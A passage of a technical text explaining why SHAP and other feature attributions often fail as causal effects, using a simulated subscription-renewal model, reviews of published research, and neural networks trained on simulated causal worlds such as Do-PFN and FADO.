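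*Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) proposes a condition called causal admissibility, under which a feature must get an attribution of zero if changing it could not have changed the outcome in any situation consistent with what we observed. The paper's counterfactual Shapley values keep this person's hidden characteristics as the evidence implies, and compare the actual outcome with what would have happened if some features had taken values typical of the population. The smile then gets zero. In the two-variable model, if X₂ equals 0.5X₁ plus independent noise, these values are 0.5 and 1.5, the same as intervening gives.

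They tested this on a similar problem with photographs of celebrities. They trained one classifier on data reweighted so that smiling and having an open mouth were unrelated. For a smiling man with his mouth closed, the observational and interventional versions both gave the smile a positive attribution, while the counterfactual version gave it one indistinguishable from zero. In another test, they compared a classifier trained on coloured digits with one that could not use colour because it was trained on grey versions. The observational attributions were the same for both classifiers, so you could not tell from them that one relied on colour.

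These tests support the method only as far as we agree with the researchers about which features mattered. Counterfactual attributions also require more knowledge than the alternatives. They belong to the top layer of Pearl's hierarchy, so even experiments may not determine them. In the digit test, the researchers could calculate only a range of possible values.

### Attributions that mislead

An attribution can be negative for a feature that has no effect on the outcome. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a doctor who measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, after the patient has eaten breakfast against instructions. Glucose depends on both the disease and the breakfast:

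glucose = 85 + 0.4 × (grams of carbohydrate) + 40 × (1 if diabetic, otherwise 0) + noise

In this example, 15% of patients are diabetic and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. For a patient with a glucose level of 125, the correct probability of diabetes is about 96% after a breakfast with 20 grams of carbohydrate and about 3% after one with 60 grams. A good model will reproduce this, and the usual Shapley values will show that a larger breakfast lowers the prediction. It does so because it can account for a high glucose reading, not because it prevents diabetes. Glucose is a collider, as birth weight was in the smoking example.

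Martin and Haufe propose intervening on the other features while only observing the one of interest, which replaces E[Y | x_j, S] with E[Y | x_j, do(S)]. Intervening on glucose breaks its link to breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast gets zero attribution. Glucose still gets a positive attribution, which means that it is informative about diabetes, not that lowering it would cure the disease. Under do-Shapley, both features would get zero, since neither causes diabetes in this example. Martin and Haufe's method needs a causal graph, and as proposed it requires fitting models for every set of features, so it does not scale to large datasets.

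A zero attribution can also mislead. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish several meanings of "irrelevant". In the chain X₁ → X₂ → Y, X₁ is irrelevant to the function 2x₂ and does not improve predictions once X₂ is known, but it is correlated with the outcome and affects it. Raskutti and colleagues prove that a feature is statistically independent of the outcome exactly when it has no effect on it, provided that the feature's values are randomly assigned, each value under consideration can occur, and the observed outcome is the one the assigned value produces. Without randomization, independence need not imply the absence of an effect, or the reverse.

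Different attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties. Some disagreement is therefore unavoidable, and the two-variable model shows that it can arise even when every calculation is correct. According to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), SHAP's results also vary with the random sample of cases it uses to fill in absent features and with the randomness of training the model.

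## A subscription-renewal model: reading attributions as effects

On real data, it is hard to check whether attributions match effects, because nobody knows the true effects. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating a company that sells subscriptions, writing the equations that determine who renews. Their article, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, is part of SHAP's documentation, and one of its five authors is Scott Lundberg, who co-created SHAP.

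They generated 10,000 customers and recorded eight features for each: discount, ad spend, monthly usage, time since the last product upgrade, bugs reported, sales calls, interactions with the company, and the state of the regional economy. Two other variables stayed out of the data. These were how much the customer needs the product and how many bugs they ran into. Multiplying out the code gives

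log odds of renewal = 1.26 × need + 0.56 × usage + 0.70 × economy + 0.35 × discount + 0.035 × sales calls + 0.105 × interactions − 0.0175 × bugs faced + 0.7 / (0.25 + t/4) − 2.8 + noise

Need is a score with a standard deviation of about 1. Usage and economy range from 0 to 1, the discount from 0 to 0.5, and t, the time since the last upgrade, from 0 to 20. Ad spend and bugs reported are not in the equation, so neither affects renewal.

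The researchers then trained XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, to predict renewal from the eight recorded features. SHAP ranked discount, ad spend and bugs reported as the three most important features. Two of these have no effect, and the third has a small effect in the opposite direction to the one SHAP showed. The researchers found the true effects by applying the do-operator, which means fixing one feature at a chosen value for everybody and rerunning the equations.

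| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP values | True effect on renewal | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewal | None | Unrecorded need raises both |
| Discount | Bigger discount, less renewal | Slightly positive | Customers with low need get bigger discounts |
| Ad spend | More spending, more renewal | None | Spending follows usage and recent upgrades |
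| Sales calls | Positive but too small | Positive | Interactions take part of the credit |
| Economy | Positive | Positive, about the same size | No difference |

### Need, bugs and discounts

Customers who need the product more report a larger share of the bugs they encounter, about 73% if their need score is 1 and 27% if it is −1. They also use the product more, so they encounter more bugs. Need also makes them more likely to renew, so bug reports predict renewal. A company that used the SHAP plot as a guide to action would wrongly conclude that adding bugs would increase renewals.

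The discount is misleading for a similar reason. In the records, customers offered large discounts renew much less often, even though going from no discount to the maximum of 50% would raise an even chance of renewing by about 4 percentage points. The sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who seem uninterested, so the average discount is 31% at a need score of −1 and 19% at a score of 1. That two-point difference in need changes the log odds of renewal by 2.52, but the 12-percentage-point difference in discount changes them by only 0.04.

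Neither pattern is a mistake in the predictive model. Like the insurer in the pneumonia example, a finance department forecasting next year's revenue should want a model that uses both.

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the general point that a model may not work the way the world does, even if its predictions match outcomes perfectly and an explanation matches the model perfectly. A perfect predictor of renewal would use bug reports, and a perfect explanation of that predictor would show that it does.

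### Ad spend and the cost of using three features

The attributions for ad spend don't match its causal effect, even though the data include everything that affects ad spend. Ad spend equals monthly usage times a random number between 0.90 and 0.99, plus 1 if the last upgrade was less than 2 time units ago, plus another 1 if it was less than 1 unit ago. It is therefore above 1 exactly when a customer has upgraded recently, and those customers are much more likely to renew. Below 1, it tracks usage almost perfectly.

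Regularization favours simple models, and a model that uses one feature summarizing two causes is simpler than one that uses both causes. Suppose an outcome equals A + B, and a third feature S also equals A + B but affects nothing. A linear model can predict perfectly with weights of 1 on A and B, or with a single weight of 1 on S. If the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, it is 2 when the model uses A and B and 1 when it uses S, so all the weight goes to S. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, the best choice is 2/3 on S and 1/3 on each cause. XGBoost's penalties work differently, but a split on ad spend can likewise replace splits on two other features.

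The error for ad spend, unlike those for bugs and discounts, should shrink with more data. Once usage and the last upgrade are known, ad spend adds no information about renewal, so the true conditional mean does not depend on it. A flexible model trained on enough customers would stop using ad spend, and marginal SHAP would then give it zero. The discount would still carry information about unrecorded need, no matter how many customers the company had.

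Using double machine learning on the existing 10,000 customers and adjusting for the other seven features, Dillon and colleagues correctly found no evidence that ad spend affects renewal (P = 0.85). A company that did not know the equations should still treat this result cautiously, because ad spend varies by only a few per cent among customers with the same usage and upgrade date. If both of the method's predictions were perfect, the estimate would depend only on that variation, and its standard error would be about 30 percentage points of renewal for each extra unit of spending (a typical customer gets about half a unit). Even a very effective campaign could then produce a high P-value.

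For the discount, double machine learning gave a large negative effect after adjusting for the same kind of list, because nothing on the list measures need well enough. To estimate the effect, the company would have to find or create discounts that do not depend on need. It could assign discounts at random, or send randomly chosen customers an email that nudges them towards an offer and use the email as an instrument. If customers qualify for a discount once they spend $5,000 a month, it could compare those just above and just below that line, who should be similar. This is called regression discontinuity. If it introduces an offer in some regions before others, it could compare how renewal changes over time in each region. This is called difference-in-differences, and it assumes that renewal would otherwise have followed the same trend in each region.

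### Sales calls and the economy

Each sales call raises the log odds of renewal by about 0.27. Of this, 0.035 is direct, 0.105 comes from the extra interaction, and about 0.126 from an increase in the customer's need for the product. Interactions equal the number of sales calls plus a small random number, which is zero for 82% of customers, so a model can use either feature with little loss of accuracy. Most of the credit in the XGBoost model went to interactions. This also happens in real studies. *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline* (2026), a study of calcium deposits in heart arteries, warns that correlated predictors may share SHAP credit.

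When the researchers trained a model on sales calls alone, its SHAP values came much closer to the true effect. Double machine learning would also need to leave out interactions, because they mediate the effect of calls on renewal. Training on calls alone works here because the simulation sets the number of calls at random. At a real company, salespeople would probably choose whom to call, and a model trained only on calls would pick up their reasons for choosing.

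The economy also varies at random in the simulation, independently of the other recorded features and of need, so nothing distorts its attribution. SHAP can draw a diagram that groups features by how much their information about the outcome overlaps, and the economy joins the other features last. Discount and bugs reported also look fairly independent of the other features, but the diagram cannot detect an unrecorded cause.

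### Is it safer to control for a variable?

Analysts often do not know whether an overlapping feature is a confounder or a consequence of the one they are studying. Dillon and colleagues suggest that controlling for it is generally safer. They reason that controlling for the wrong feature tends to hide or split a real effect, while leaving out a confounder tends to make a nonexistent effect appear real.

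The advice works for ad spend but can fail for a different question about the same simulation. Suppose the company obtains server logs that count the bugs each customer met, and wants to know how much each bug reduces the chance of renewal. Only usage affects that count, so adjusting for usage alone gives the true effect, a drop of 0.0175 in the log odds of renewal per bug. A cautious analyst might also control for the number of bugs each customer reported, which is recorded before the renewal decision and strongly associated with it.

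Bugs reported are a collider, because both the number of bugs and the customer's need affect them. Take customers with average usage who reported exactly one bug:

| Bugs they met | Average need score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.07 |
| 3 | −0.60 |

Someone who met one bug and reported it is probably keen on the product, while someone who met three and reported one probably isn't. Among customers who reported the same number of bugs, each extra bug met goes with a drop of about 0.7 in need. Controlling for reports therefore makes bugs look roughly fifty times as harmful as they are, instead of hiding their effect.

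Controlling for a consequence of the outcome biases the estimated effect even in a randomized trial. Suppose a randomly assigned discount raises renewal from 30% to 40%. The company sends a welcome-back email to everyone who renews, and half of them open it. Everyone who opened the email renewed, with or without the discount. Among the rest, 25% renewed with the discount and 17.6% without it. Averaging the discount's effect over the two groups, weighted by size, gives about 6 points instead of 10.

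Conditioning on a variable that both the treatment and the outcome influence can also make a treatment with no effect appear to have one. Suppose 30% of customers renew with or without a discount, and the company surveys everyone who renewed or received a discount. Among those surveyed, 30% of people with a discount renewed, compared with 100% of people without one, because people without a discount were surveyed only if they had renewed.

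The advice is therefore reasonable for variables fixed before the treatment, apart from the usually small bias from M-shaped graphs. For later variables, the analyst needs to know what caused them. A company can often tell from the dates in its records which variables came before the treatment, but this order can't be recovered from the model's input, which is a single row of eight numbers.

### Causal readings in published research

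Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, an older tool that fits a simple linear model to the output of a complex one near a single case. Of these papers, 42% clearly presented the explanations as facts about the data instead of the model, and another 15% used ambiguous wording. About three-quarters of the clear cases were in leading journals. Some of the claims were descriptive, and two things can vary together without one causing the other. Others were plainly causal, such as the claim that raising the three features with the highest SHAP values would raise the outcome.

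They also simulated 5,000 loan applications with known rules and trained a neural network that was right 86% of the time. In its prediction for an applicant called John, having no late payments had the largest positive attribution, although credit score mattered most in the rules. Being married had a negative attribution, although it helped slightly in the rules.

Part of this disagreement comes from what SHAP measures. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between this person's value and the average. Late payments lower the chance of approval, but the average applicant has 12 and John has none, so his SHAP value for late payments is positive. Anyone who reads this positive value as the direction of the effect gets the sign wrong, although the calculation is correct. Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing each SHAP value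 by the difference from the average, which recovers the coefficient in this simple case. That would not fix the sign for marriage. The wrong sign there probably reflects an error in the network, because the true weight of marriage is a fiftieth of the weight of credit score.

Medical studies that use ordinary regression often make the same mistake. In *Prediction or causality?*, Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021) looked at 180 observational studies in leading journals and found that 26% confused prediction with causation. Of the 47 prediction studies, 14 interpreted their predictors causally. One presented a dementia risk score and described a high body mass index as protective.

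Romo, Barcellini and colleagues (2025), in *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature*, found a much higher rate, 32 out of 40, among studies of drug-resistant tuberculosis. Thirty had a predictive question or method. Half of these interpreted predictors causally, and 19 recommended or proposed changing them. Romo and colleagues suggest that their rate may be higher because the earlier review covered only top-ranked journals. They also attribute the belief that smoking protected people from COVID-19, which led to unproductive research on nicotine, partly to such misreadings.

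The largest study, by Calvin Isch, Duncan Watts and three colleagues, concerns wording in general. They used language models to classify 194,631 social science articles, each based on a single snapshot of data. The news site Silicon Canals reports that the share using causal language about their own results in the title or abstract stayed near 20% from 1980 to 2000, then rose to more than 60% by 2024. In an experiment with 1,105 people, readers often took such wording as causal evidence, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026). Few of these articles are likely to involve SHAP, so the figures show how readily people read associations as effects, but not how often they misread attributions.

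Banning causal words may not help. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, a review of medical studies, reports that the journal JAMA allows causal language only for randomized trials. Yet 59 of the 66 articles it reviewed used the term "risk factor", and some treated risk factors as targets for intervention. Romo and colleagues likewise argue that discouraging causal language makes it easier to confuse the two aims, because authors then don't have to say which aim they have.

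Papers that use SHAP now commonly warn against reading attributions as effects. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* (2026), on fertility treatment, states that a high attribution for embryo quality or a woman's age is not evidence that changing it would change the chance of a live birth. But some papers come close to ignoring their own warning. *Non-invasive opportunistic screening for diabetes mellitus* (2026) describes its SHAP values as associations, then ranks six "modifiable" features such as diet, sleep and smoking and simulates changes to them. *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities* (2026) also says it will keep prediction and causation separate, but it adapts a method for finding modifiable risk factors to broadband policy. Simulating changes to a model's inputs may help decide whom to screen, but a reader looking for advice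 on diet will probably take the result as a forecast of what would happen if they changed what they eat.

### What attributions are good for

Attributions can help find faults in a model before anyone uses it. If the renewal model had included the welcome-back email, the email would probably have had a huge attribution, and somebody would have noticed that it arrives only after the customer renews. Using information that is not available when the prediction is needed is called leakage. *From virtual pregnancy to digital twin obstetrics* (2026) recommends explanations for catching leakage and spurious correlations in pregnancy models. Flood researchers writing on the European Geosciences Union (EGU) blog note that latitude and longitude may help a model encode regional patterns without physically controlling floods. If attributions show that a model relies on them, that is a reason to test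 it in a new region.

This use has limits, at least for images. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs after adding a watermark to 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. The networks relied on the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on new images with the same imbalance, but 0.79 when cats and dogs had watermarks equally often. However, five attribution methods highlighted the watermark about as strongly in networks trained on balanced watermarks or on none. Whether a test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the watermarked area received, while the watermark's role in training explained at most 3%. The highlighted areas resembled the output of a simple edge detector. An auditor could not have told from the highlighting which networks relied on the watermark, but could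 have told from the drop in AUC. It is therefore safer to treat an attribution as a reason to run such a test than as a substitute for it.

Attributions can also suggest causal hypotheses, which is how Ragodos and colleagues recommend using them. For example, after seeing the pattern for sales calls, the renewal company could test whether calls affect renewals by calling a random selection of customers.

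A company could instead train a model to predict the discount each customer receives. The attributions would show which recorded features go with the sales staff's decisions, which might prompt someone to ask the staff what else they consider and so discover that they consider need. *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) lists two other models that are commonly explained, one of the outcome under a stated treatment and one of how the treatment's effect differs between people. It shows why none of the three reliably identifies confounders. An instrument may strongly predict who gets treatment without otherwise affecting the outcome, a feature may predict the outcome without influencing treatment, and a confounder that raises everyone's outcome equally does not appear in the differences between effects.

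Their alternative attributes the confounding bias. For each set S of covariates, they take the average difference between treated and untreated people who match on S, and subtract the average effect found by adjusting for every covariate. This gives the bias that remains after matching on S. The value function is minus this remaining bias, so the attributions add up to the bias of the unadjusted comparison. In the kidney stone data, stone size is the only covariate, so it would get the whole bias of −4.6 − 5.4 = −10 percentage points.

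The method assumes that the full list of covariates removes all confounding, so it could not have found product need in the renewal data. It also requires estimates for many sets of covariates. Instead of training a new model for each set, Brockschmidt and colleagues use TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on simulated tables.

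## Networks trained on simulated causal worlds

TabPFN, which Brockschmidt and colleagues used to avoid training many separate models, is a prior-data fitted network. Its developers trained it on millions of simulated tables, and it can predict missing outcomes in a new table without further training. Since 2025, several research groups have trained networks of this kind to estimate causal effects. From an observational table, these networks predict what would happen under an action, often within seconds.

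This does not contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, even though the input contains no experiments and no causal graph, because the extra information comes from the simulator that produced the training tables.

### Learning from simulated experiments

Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, trained a network to predict the effect of a yes-or-no treatment. Each round of training went as follows:

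1. Draw a structural causal model at random, including its graph, equations and noise.
2. Run the equations to produce an observational table of covariates, treatments and outcomes.
3. Replace the equation for the treatment with a chosen value, and run the equations again for new cases.
4. Give the network the observational table, plus the covariates and chosen treatment of each new case. Adjust its parameters so that it better predicts the outcomes from step 3.

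The researchers repeated this for millions of causal models. Step 3 is possible because they wrote the equations.

Like these networks, Gordon and colleagues' random forest learned from the results of interventions, but its data came from real advertising trials rather than worlds that researchers made up.

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, prove what such a network learns. If training uses squared loss, the best possible output for a table D is

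E[τ(M) | D] = Σ_M τ(M) P(M | D)

where M runs over the causal models that the simulator can produce, and τ(M) is the true effect in each. This is the conditional mean again, with the whole table as the "features" and the effect as the "outcome". By Bayes' rule, the weight P(M | D) is proportional to P(D | M) P(M), which is how well the model fits the table times how often the simulator draws it.

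As the table grows, models that do not reproduce the observed distribution lose all their weight. The remaining models fit equally well, so their relative weights depend only on P(M), which is how often the simulator draws each model. If they all have the same effect, the output converges to the truth. Otherwise it converges to an average of their effects, weighted by P(M).

Three causal models could have produced the coin table, in which X and Y agree 80% of the time. The effect of X on Y is 0.6 in one of them and zero in the other two. If a simulator draws the three equally often, the best output is 0.2, which is wrong for all three models. If nine out of ten draws are the model in which X causes Y, the best output is 0.54.

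### What each simulator assumes

Do-PFN's simulator produces some worlds with hidden confounders and some without. The network returns a distribution for the outcome, which should be wide if the table leaves the effect uncertain. Robertson and colleagues tested it on 100 simulated datasets for each of six causal graphs. It predicted outcomes under an action better than ordinary regression models did. It also did better than a network they had trained on the same simulator to predict ordinary outcomes, so the improvement came from the simulated interventions. In the graph where a hidden confounder made the effect unidentifiable, Do-PFN's distribution was suitably wide. Robertson and colleagues stress that their proof does not mean the network can estimate every causal effect, because the guarantee holds only on average over the simulator's worlds.

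Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) trained the network in *CausalPFN* only on simulated worlds with no unmeasured confounding. According to Stith and colleagues, *CausalPFN* proves that the network's estimate of an effect converges to the truth as the table grows if and only if the effect is identifiable within the simulated worlds. A hidden confounder in a real table would not make the network's output more uncertain, because its training data contained none. With more data, the output would become less uncertain but still be wrong.

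Yuchen Ma and colleagues built a third model, CausalFM, as three separate networks, one each for back-door adjustment, the front-door formula and instruments. To choose one, the user has to know which set of assumptions applies.

Stith and colleagues compared the three on two versions of a benchmark based on a 1986 study of job training. The benchmark uses real covariates, and a simulator generates outcomes from them, so there is no unmeasured confounding and the true average effect is known. The errors below are percentages of that effect.

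| Method | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 17% | 24% |
| Do-PFN | 88% | 89% |
| CausalFM (back-door network) | 94% | 95% |
| Separate models for treated and untreated people | 28% | 4% |
| Propensity score weighting | 15% | 8% |
| Double machine learning | 34% | 29% |

CausalPFN did about as well as conventional methods and took 18 seconds, while most of them needed about half an hour for training and tuning. An analyst willing to assume no unmeasured confounding would save a lot of time by using it.

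Do-PFN and CausalFM returned only a small fraction of the true effect. We would partly expect this from Do-PFN, because in some of its simulated worlds a hidden confounder explains the association and the effect is small or zero. But that can't explain CausalFM's result, because its back-door network was trained only on simulated worlds without hidden confounding.

CausalPFN does worse when its assumption of no hidden confounder is false. In *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026), its error was 0.21 in the back-door setting, but 0.49 in the front-door setting and 0.52 in the instrument setting, both of which allow a hidden confounder. Do-PFN's error was 0.36 in the back-door setting and 0.37 in the front-door setting. A neural network that applied the front-door formula had a lower error than both models in the front-door setting, at 0.23.

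A simulator can also cause bias even if it includes every kind of causal graph. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) points out that a simulator that draws the equations for treatment and outcome at random rarely produces tables with strong confounding, even by recorded variables. A network trained on that simulator's tables can give a biased estimate of the average effect, and for some simulators the bias remains however large the real table is. The paper proposes a correction that analysts can apply after the network has made its estimate.

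### How noise can reveal direction

The observational distribution can sometimes determine the direction of an arrow if we assume a certain kind of equation. The best-known example is LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, which Shohei Shimizu and colleagues proposed in 2006. It assumes that every equation is linear, that the noise in different equations is independent and non-Gaussian (not normally distributed), and that there are no cycles or hidden common causes.

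Suppose that X is usually 0 but equals 10 in a tenth of cases. A separate noise term E has the same distribution, and Y = X + E. The noise is skewed, because it is mostly zero with occasional large values. A large dataset would contain four kinds of case:

| Share of cases | X | Y | Left over after predicting Y from X (Y − X − 1) | Left over after predicting X from Y (X − Y/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
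| 81% | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 9% | 10 | 10 | −1 | 5 |
| 9% | 0 | 10 | 9 | −5 |
| 1% | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |

The best linear prediction of Y is X + 1, because E averages 1. The prediction error is 9 in a tenth of cases and −1 in the rest, whether X is 0 or 10, so it is independent of X, as the assumptions require. The best linear prediction of X is Y/2. Its error is 0 when Y is 0 or 20, and 5 or −5 when Y is 10, so it depends on Y even though the two are uncorrelated. A linear equation for X in terms of Y with independent noise therefore cannot have produced these data, and the arrow must run from X to Y.

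This method would fail if X and E were normally distributed. The remainder from predicting X from Y would still be uncorrelated with Y, and jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent. Both causal directions would fit equally well, and more data would not help distinguish them.

The method does not contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because a hidden common cause that picked one of the four rows at random would also reproduce the table. LiNGAM gets its answer by assuming that there are no hidden common causes.

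*FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) lists other assumptions that can reveal direction, such as nonlinear equations with additive noise, or normal noise with the same variance in every equation. It notes that all of these are hard to verify and that real systems may violate them. The paper's network takes a table and returns a probability for each arrow and each hidden common cause. On 14 real and partly simulated datasets, its average F₁ score, which balances missed arrows against false ones and has a maximum of 1, was 0.53. The best of the 18 other methods scored 0.52. Recovering a causal graph from observational data is therefore still very unreliable.

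### What FADO does

Do-PFN and CausalPFN estimate the effect of one treatment that the user points out. FADO (Feature-wise Amortized Do-Operators), from November 2026, returns an effect for every feature in the table, as an alternative to SHAP. For feature i it estimates

τ_i = (E[Y | do(X_i = +1)] − E[Y | do(X_i = −1)]) / σ_Y

where X_i is in standard deviations from its mean and σ_Y is the standard deviation of the outcome. An effect of 0.5 means that moving the feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above raises the outcome by half a standard deviation. (If both high and low values raise the outcome equally, τ_i is zero although the feature matters.)

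Flaxman and colleagues trained FADO on about 1.2 million simulated tables, each with 512 rows and between 3 and 15 features. The simulator mixes 11 families of causal model, some with linear equations and others with polynomials or small random neural networks. About a sixth of the tables come from models with a hidden confounder. The noise for each variable comes from one of seven distributions, only one of which is normal, so most tables contain clues about causal direction.

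The researchers first tested it on new causal models from the same families, each with five features. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and the true effects.

| Simulated worlds | FADO | LiNGAM | Double machine learning | SHAP | Plain correlation with Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, non-normal noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Linear, normal noise | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
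| Polynomial equations | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Neural-network equations | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Linear, with a hidden confounder | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Linear, some yes-or-no features | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

LiNGAM is almost perfect when its assumptions hold and much worse in most other worlds. FADO does well in more kinds of world because its simulator included them all. Its two weakest results are for normal noise and hidden confounders, where different causal models can produce the same table. It still beats the other methods there, because averaging over the compatible models works better than ignoring most of them. It can also use regularities in how the simulator builds worlds, such as the fact that a direct effect in the linear worlds is either absent or fairly large.

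SHAP and double machine learning do no better than plain correlation, and usually do worse. The comparison is somewhat unfair to double machine learning because the researchers applied it to every feature, whereas an analyst studying one treatment would choose covariates suited to it. Methods that hold the other features fixed also miss effects that pass through those features. In a chain X₁ → X₂ → Y, the true effect of X₁ averaged 1.08, while its SHAP score was 0.08 and FADO's estimate was 0.56.

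That estimate is only about half the true effect. A high correlation means a method gets the order and relative sizes of the effects right, but Flaxman and colleagues say FADO does not estimate the sizes themselves accurately. Its confidence intervals are also too narrow. They come from running the network on resampled versions of the same table, which measures the error from a finite sample but not the uncertainty about which of the causal models compatible with the data is true. In linear worlds, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect 82% of the time with non-normal noise and 39% of the time with normal noise.

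FADO had an advantage in these tests because the same simulator produced both the training and the test worlds. The researchers also tested it on real covariates, from datasets such as Californian house prices, with simulated outcomes. In five such tests, the correlation between FADO's estimates and the true effects fell to between 0.48 and 0.70. Ordinary regression did slightly better than FADO in the two tests with linear outcomes and much worse in the other three.

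### Proxies, leaks and real experiments

To test whether FADO ignores features that have no effect, the researchers added decoys to another set of real covariates with simulated outcomes. A proxy is correlated with a true cause, and a leak is a function of the outcome, like the welcome-back email in the renewal example. The table gives the range of the average estimate, ignoring its sign, over six tests (three for the last row), where the correct value is always zero.

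| Decoy | FADO | Plain correlation | Regression on all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Below 0.01 | 0.02–0.03 | Below 0.01 |
| Proxy | 0.18–0.53 | 0.51–0.96 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Leak | 0.35–1.12 | 1.93–1.99 | 1.04–1.86 |
| Noisy copy of a hidden confounder | 0.34–0.81 | 0.55–1.14 | 0.06–0.37 |

These results do not support Flaxman and colleagues' claim that FADO gives proxies an effect of zero. Regression handles proxies far better, because a proxy adds nothing once the true causes are in the model. FADO is the best of the three on leaks, though its estimates are still large.

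They then used a real marketing experiment, in which a company had sent an email about men's clothing to randomly chosen customers and recorded who visited its website. They added a proxy for the email, a column leaking the outcome, and three columns of noise. The table given to FADO did not identify which column was the treatment.

| Column | True effect | FADO's estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
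| Email | 0.22 | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.09) |
| Proxy for the email | 0 | 0.16 (0.02 to 0.36) |
| Leak from the outcome | 0 | 1.03 (0.67 to 1.32) |

FADO missed the only effect the experiment had established, and assigned the largest effect to the leak, a column that could not have affected the outcome. The second error probably occurred because the leak was the outcome plus some noise. When two variables are nearly identical, little remains after predicting one from the other, so there is little information about which causes which. An analyst with the dates of each record would have ruled out the leak as a cause immediately.

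A laboratory device with coloured lights and sensors gave a similar result. Researchers can set each light independently, so they know the true effects on a light sensor. FADO estimated that a second, infrared sensor had an effect of 0.92 on the first, when it has none. It estimated 0.66 for the blue light, the strongest real cause, whose true effect was 1.70. The lights almost fully determined the infrared reading, which made it an extreme proxy.

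The most realistic-looking test used 124 real randomized trials. The researchers gave FADO each trial's data and compared its estimate of the treatment's effect with the difference in average outcome between the trial's two groups. The correlation was 0.85 for FADO and 0.96 for CausalPFN.

The treatment was assigned at random, so there was no confounding to remove, and the test can't show whether either network is able to remove it. Subtracting one group's average from the other's would have scored exactly 1, because that difference was the benchmark. The test does show that the networks usually do not treat a real effect as confounding, and CausalPFN does better on that measure. To test whether the networks can remove confounding, researchers could give them observational records and compare their answers with a separate trial, as Gordon and colleagues did with Facebook's data.

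### Returning a range

If the data cannot determine an effect, a network could return every value of the effect that the data allow. Bellot and Dhir (2026) designed a simulator for this purpose in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*. It covers every causal model whose observed variables take a limited number of values.

With two yes-or-no variables, where X may affect Y and a hidden variable may affect both, every such model amounts to dividing people into eight types. A person's X is 0 or 1, and their Y is always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. The simulator draws the shares of the eight types at random. This rules out no possible model in advance, so with enough data the extremes of the network's output converge to the limits of what the data allow. For the coin table, those limits are −0.2 and +0.8, as found earlier.

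In tests on two yes-or-no variables, the ranges almost always contained the correct value. With 400 rows they were 0.63 wide on average, the same as those from a slower conventional method. The approach has not yet been shown to work for larger problems, and the number of types grows very quickly. A variable with three yes-or-no causes can respond to them in 256 ways.

Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, trained a network that does a sensitivity analysis, like the one for hormone therapy. The user enters a table and a limit on the strength of hidden confounding, defined as how much the hidden variable's distribution among people who got a treatment can differ from its distribution among everyone with the same covariates. The network returns the lowest and highest average outcomes consistent with the table and the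 limit. The user can raise the limit to find out how much confounding it would take for the range of effects to include zero.

This network was harder to train than the others because a simulated world has one true effect but no ready-made bounds. The researchers had to calculate the bounds for each world by searching for the hidden confounding that would shift the outcome the most within the limit.

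Javurek and colleagues considered having the network return a distribution for the effect and taking an interval from it. They rejected this because data can determine only the ends of the range, and the simulator alone determines the distribution between them. In the coin example, if the simulator made X the cause in 97% of the worlds that fit the table, 97% of the distribution would be at 0.6. A 95% interval could then exclude zero, even though zero also fits the table. Do-PFN's distribution has the same problem. It is well calibrated for worlds drawn from its simulator but may not be for real ones.

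### Relaxing assumptions or hiding them

Robertson and colleagues present Do-PFN as a method that does not require experiments, a known causal graph or the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) argues that existing causal networks cannot flag unidentifiable effects or tell a real effect from a confounded association. That criticism is fair for a network trained only on simulated worlds without hidden confounders, but it is too harsh on Do-PFN, whose output becomes more spread out when a hidden confounder is possible.

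Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026), in *Computational Identifiability*, go further and propose a new definition of identifiability. Under their definition, an effect is identifiable if a computer search can find an estimator φ that is usually close to the true effect θ across the simulated worlds:

P(|φ − θ| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

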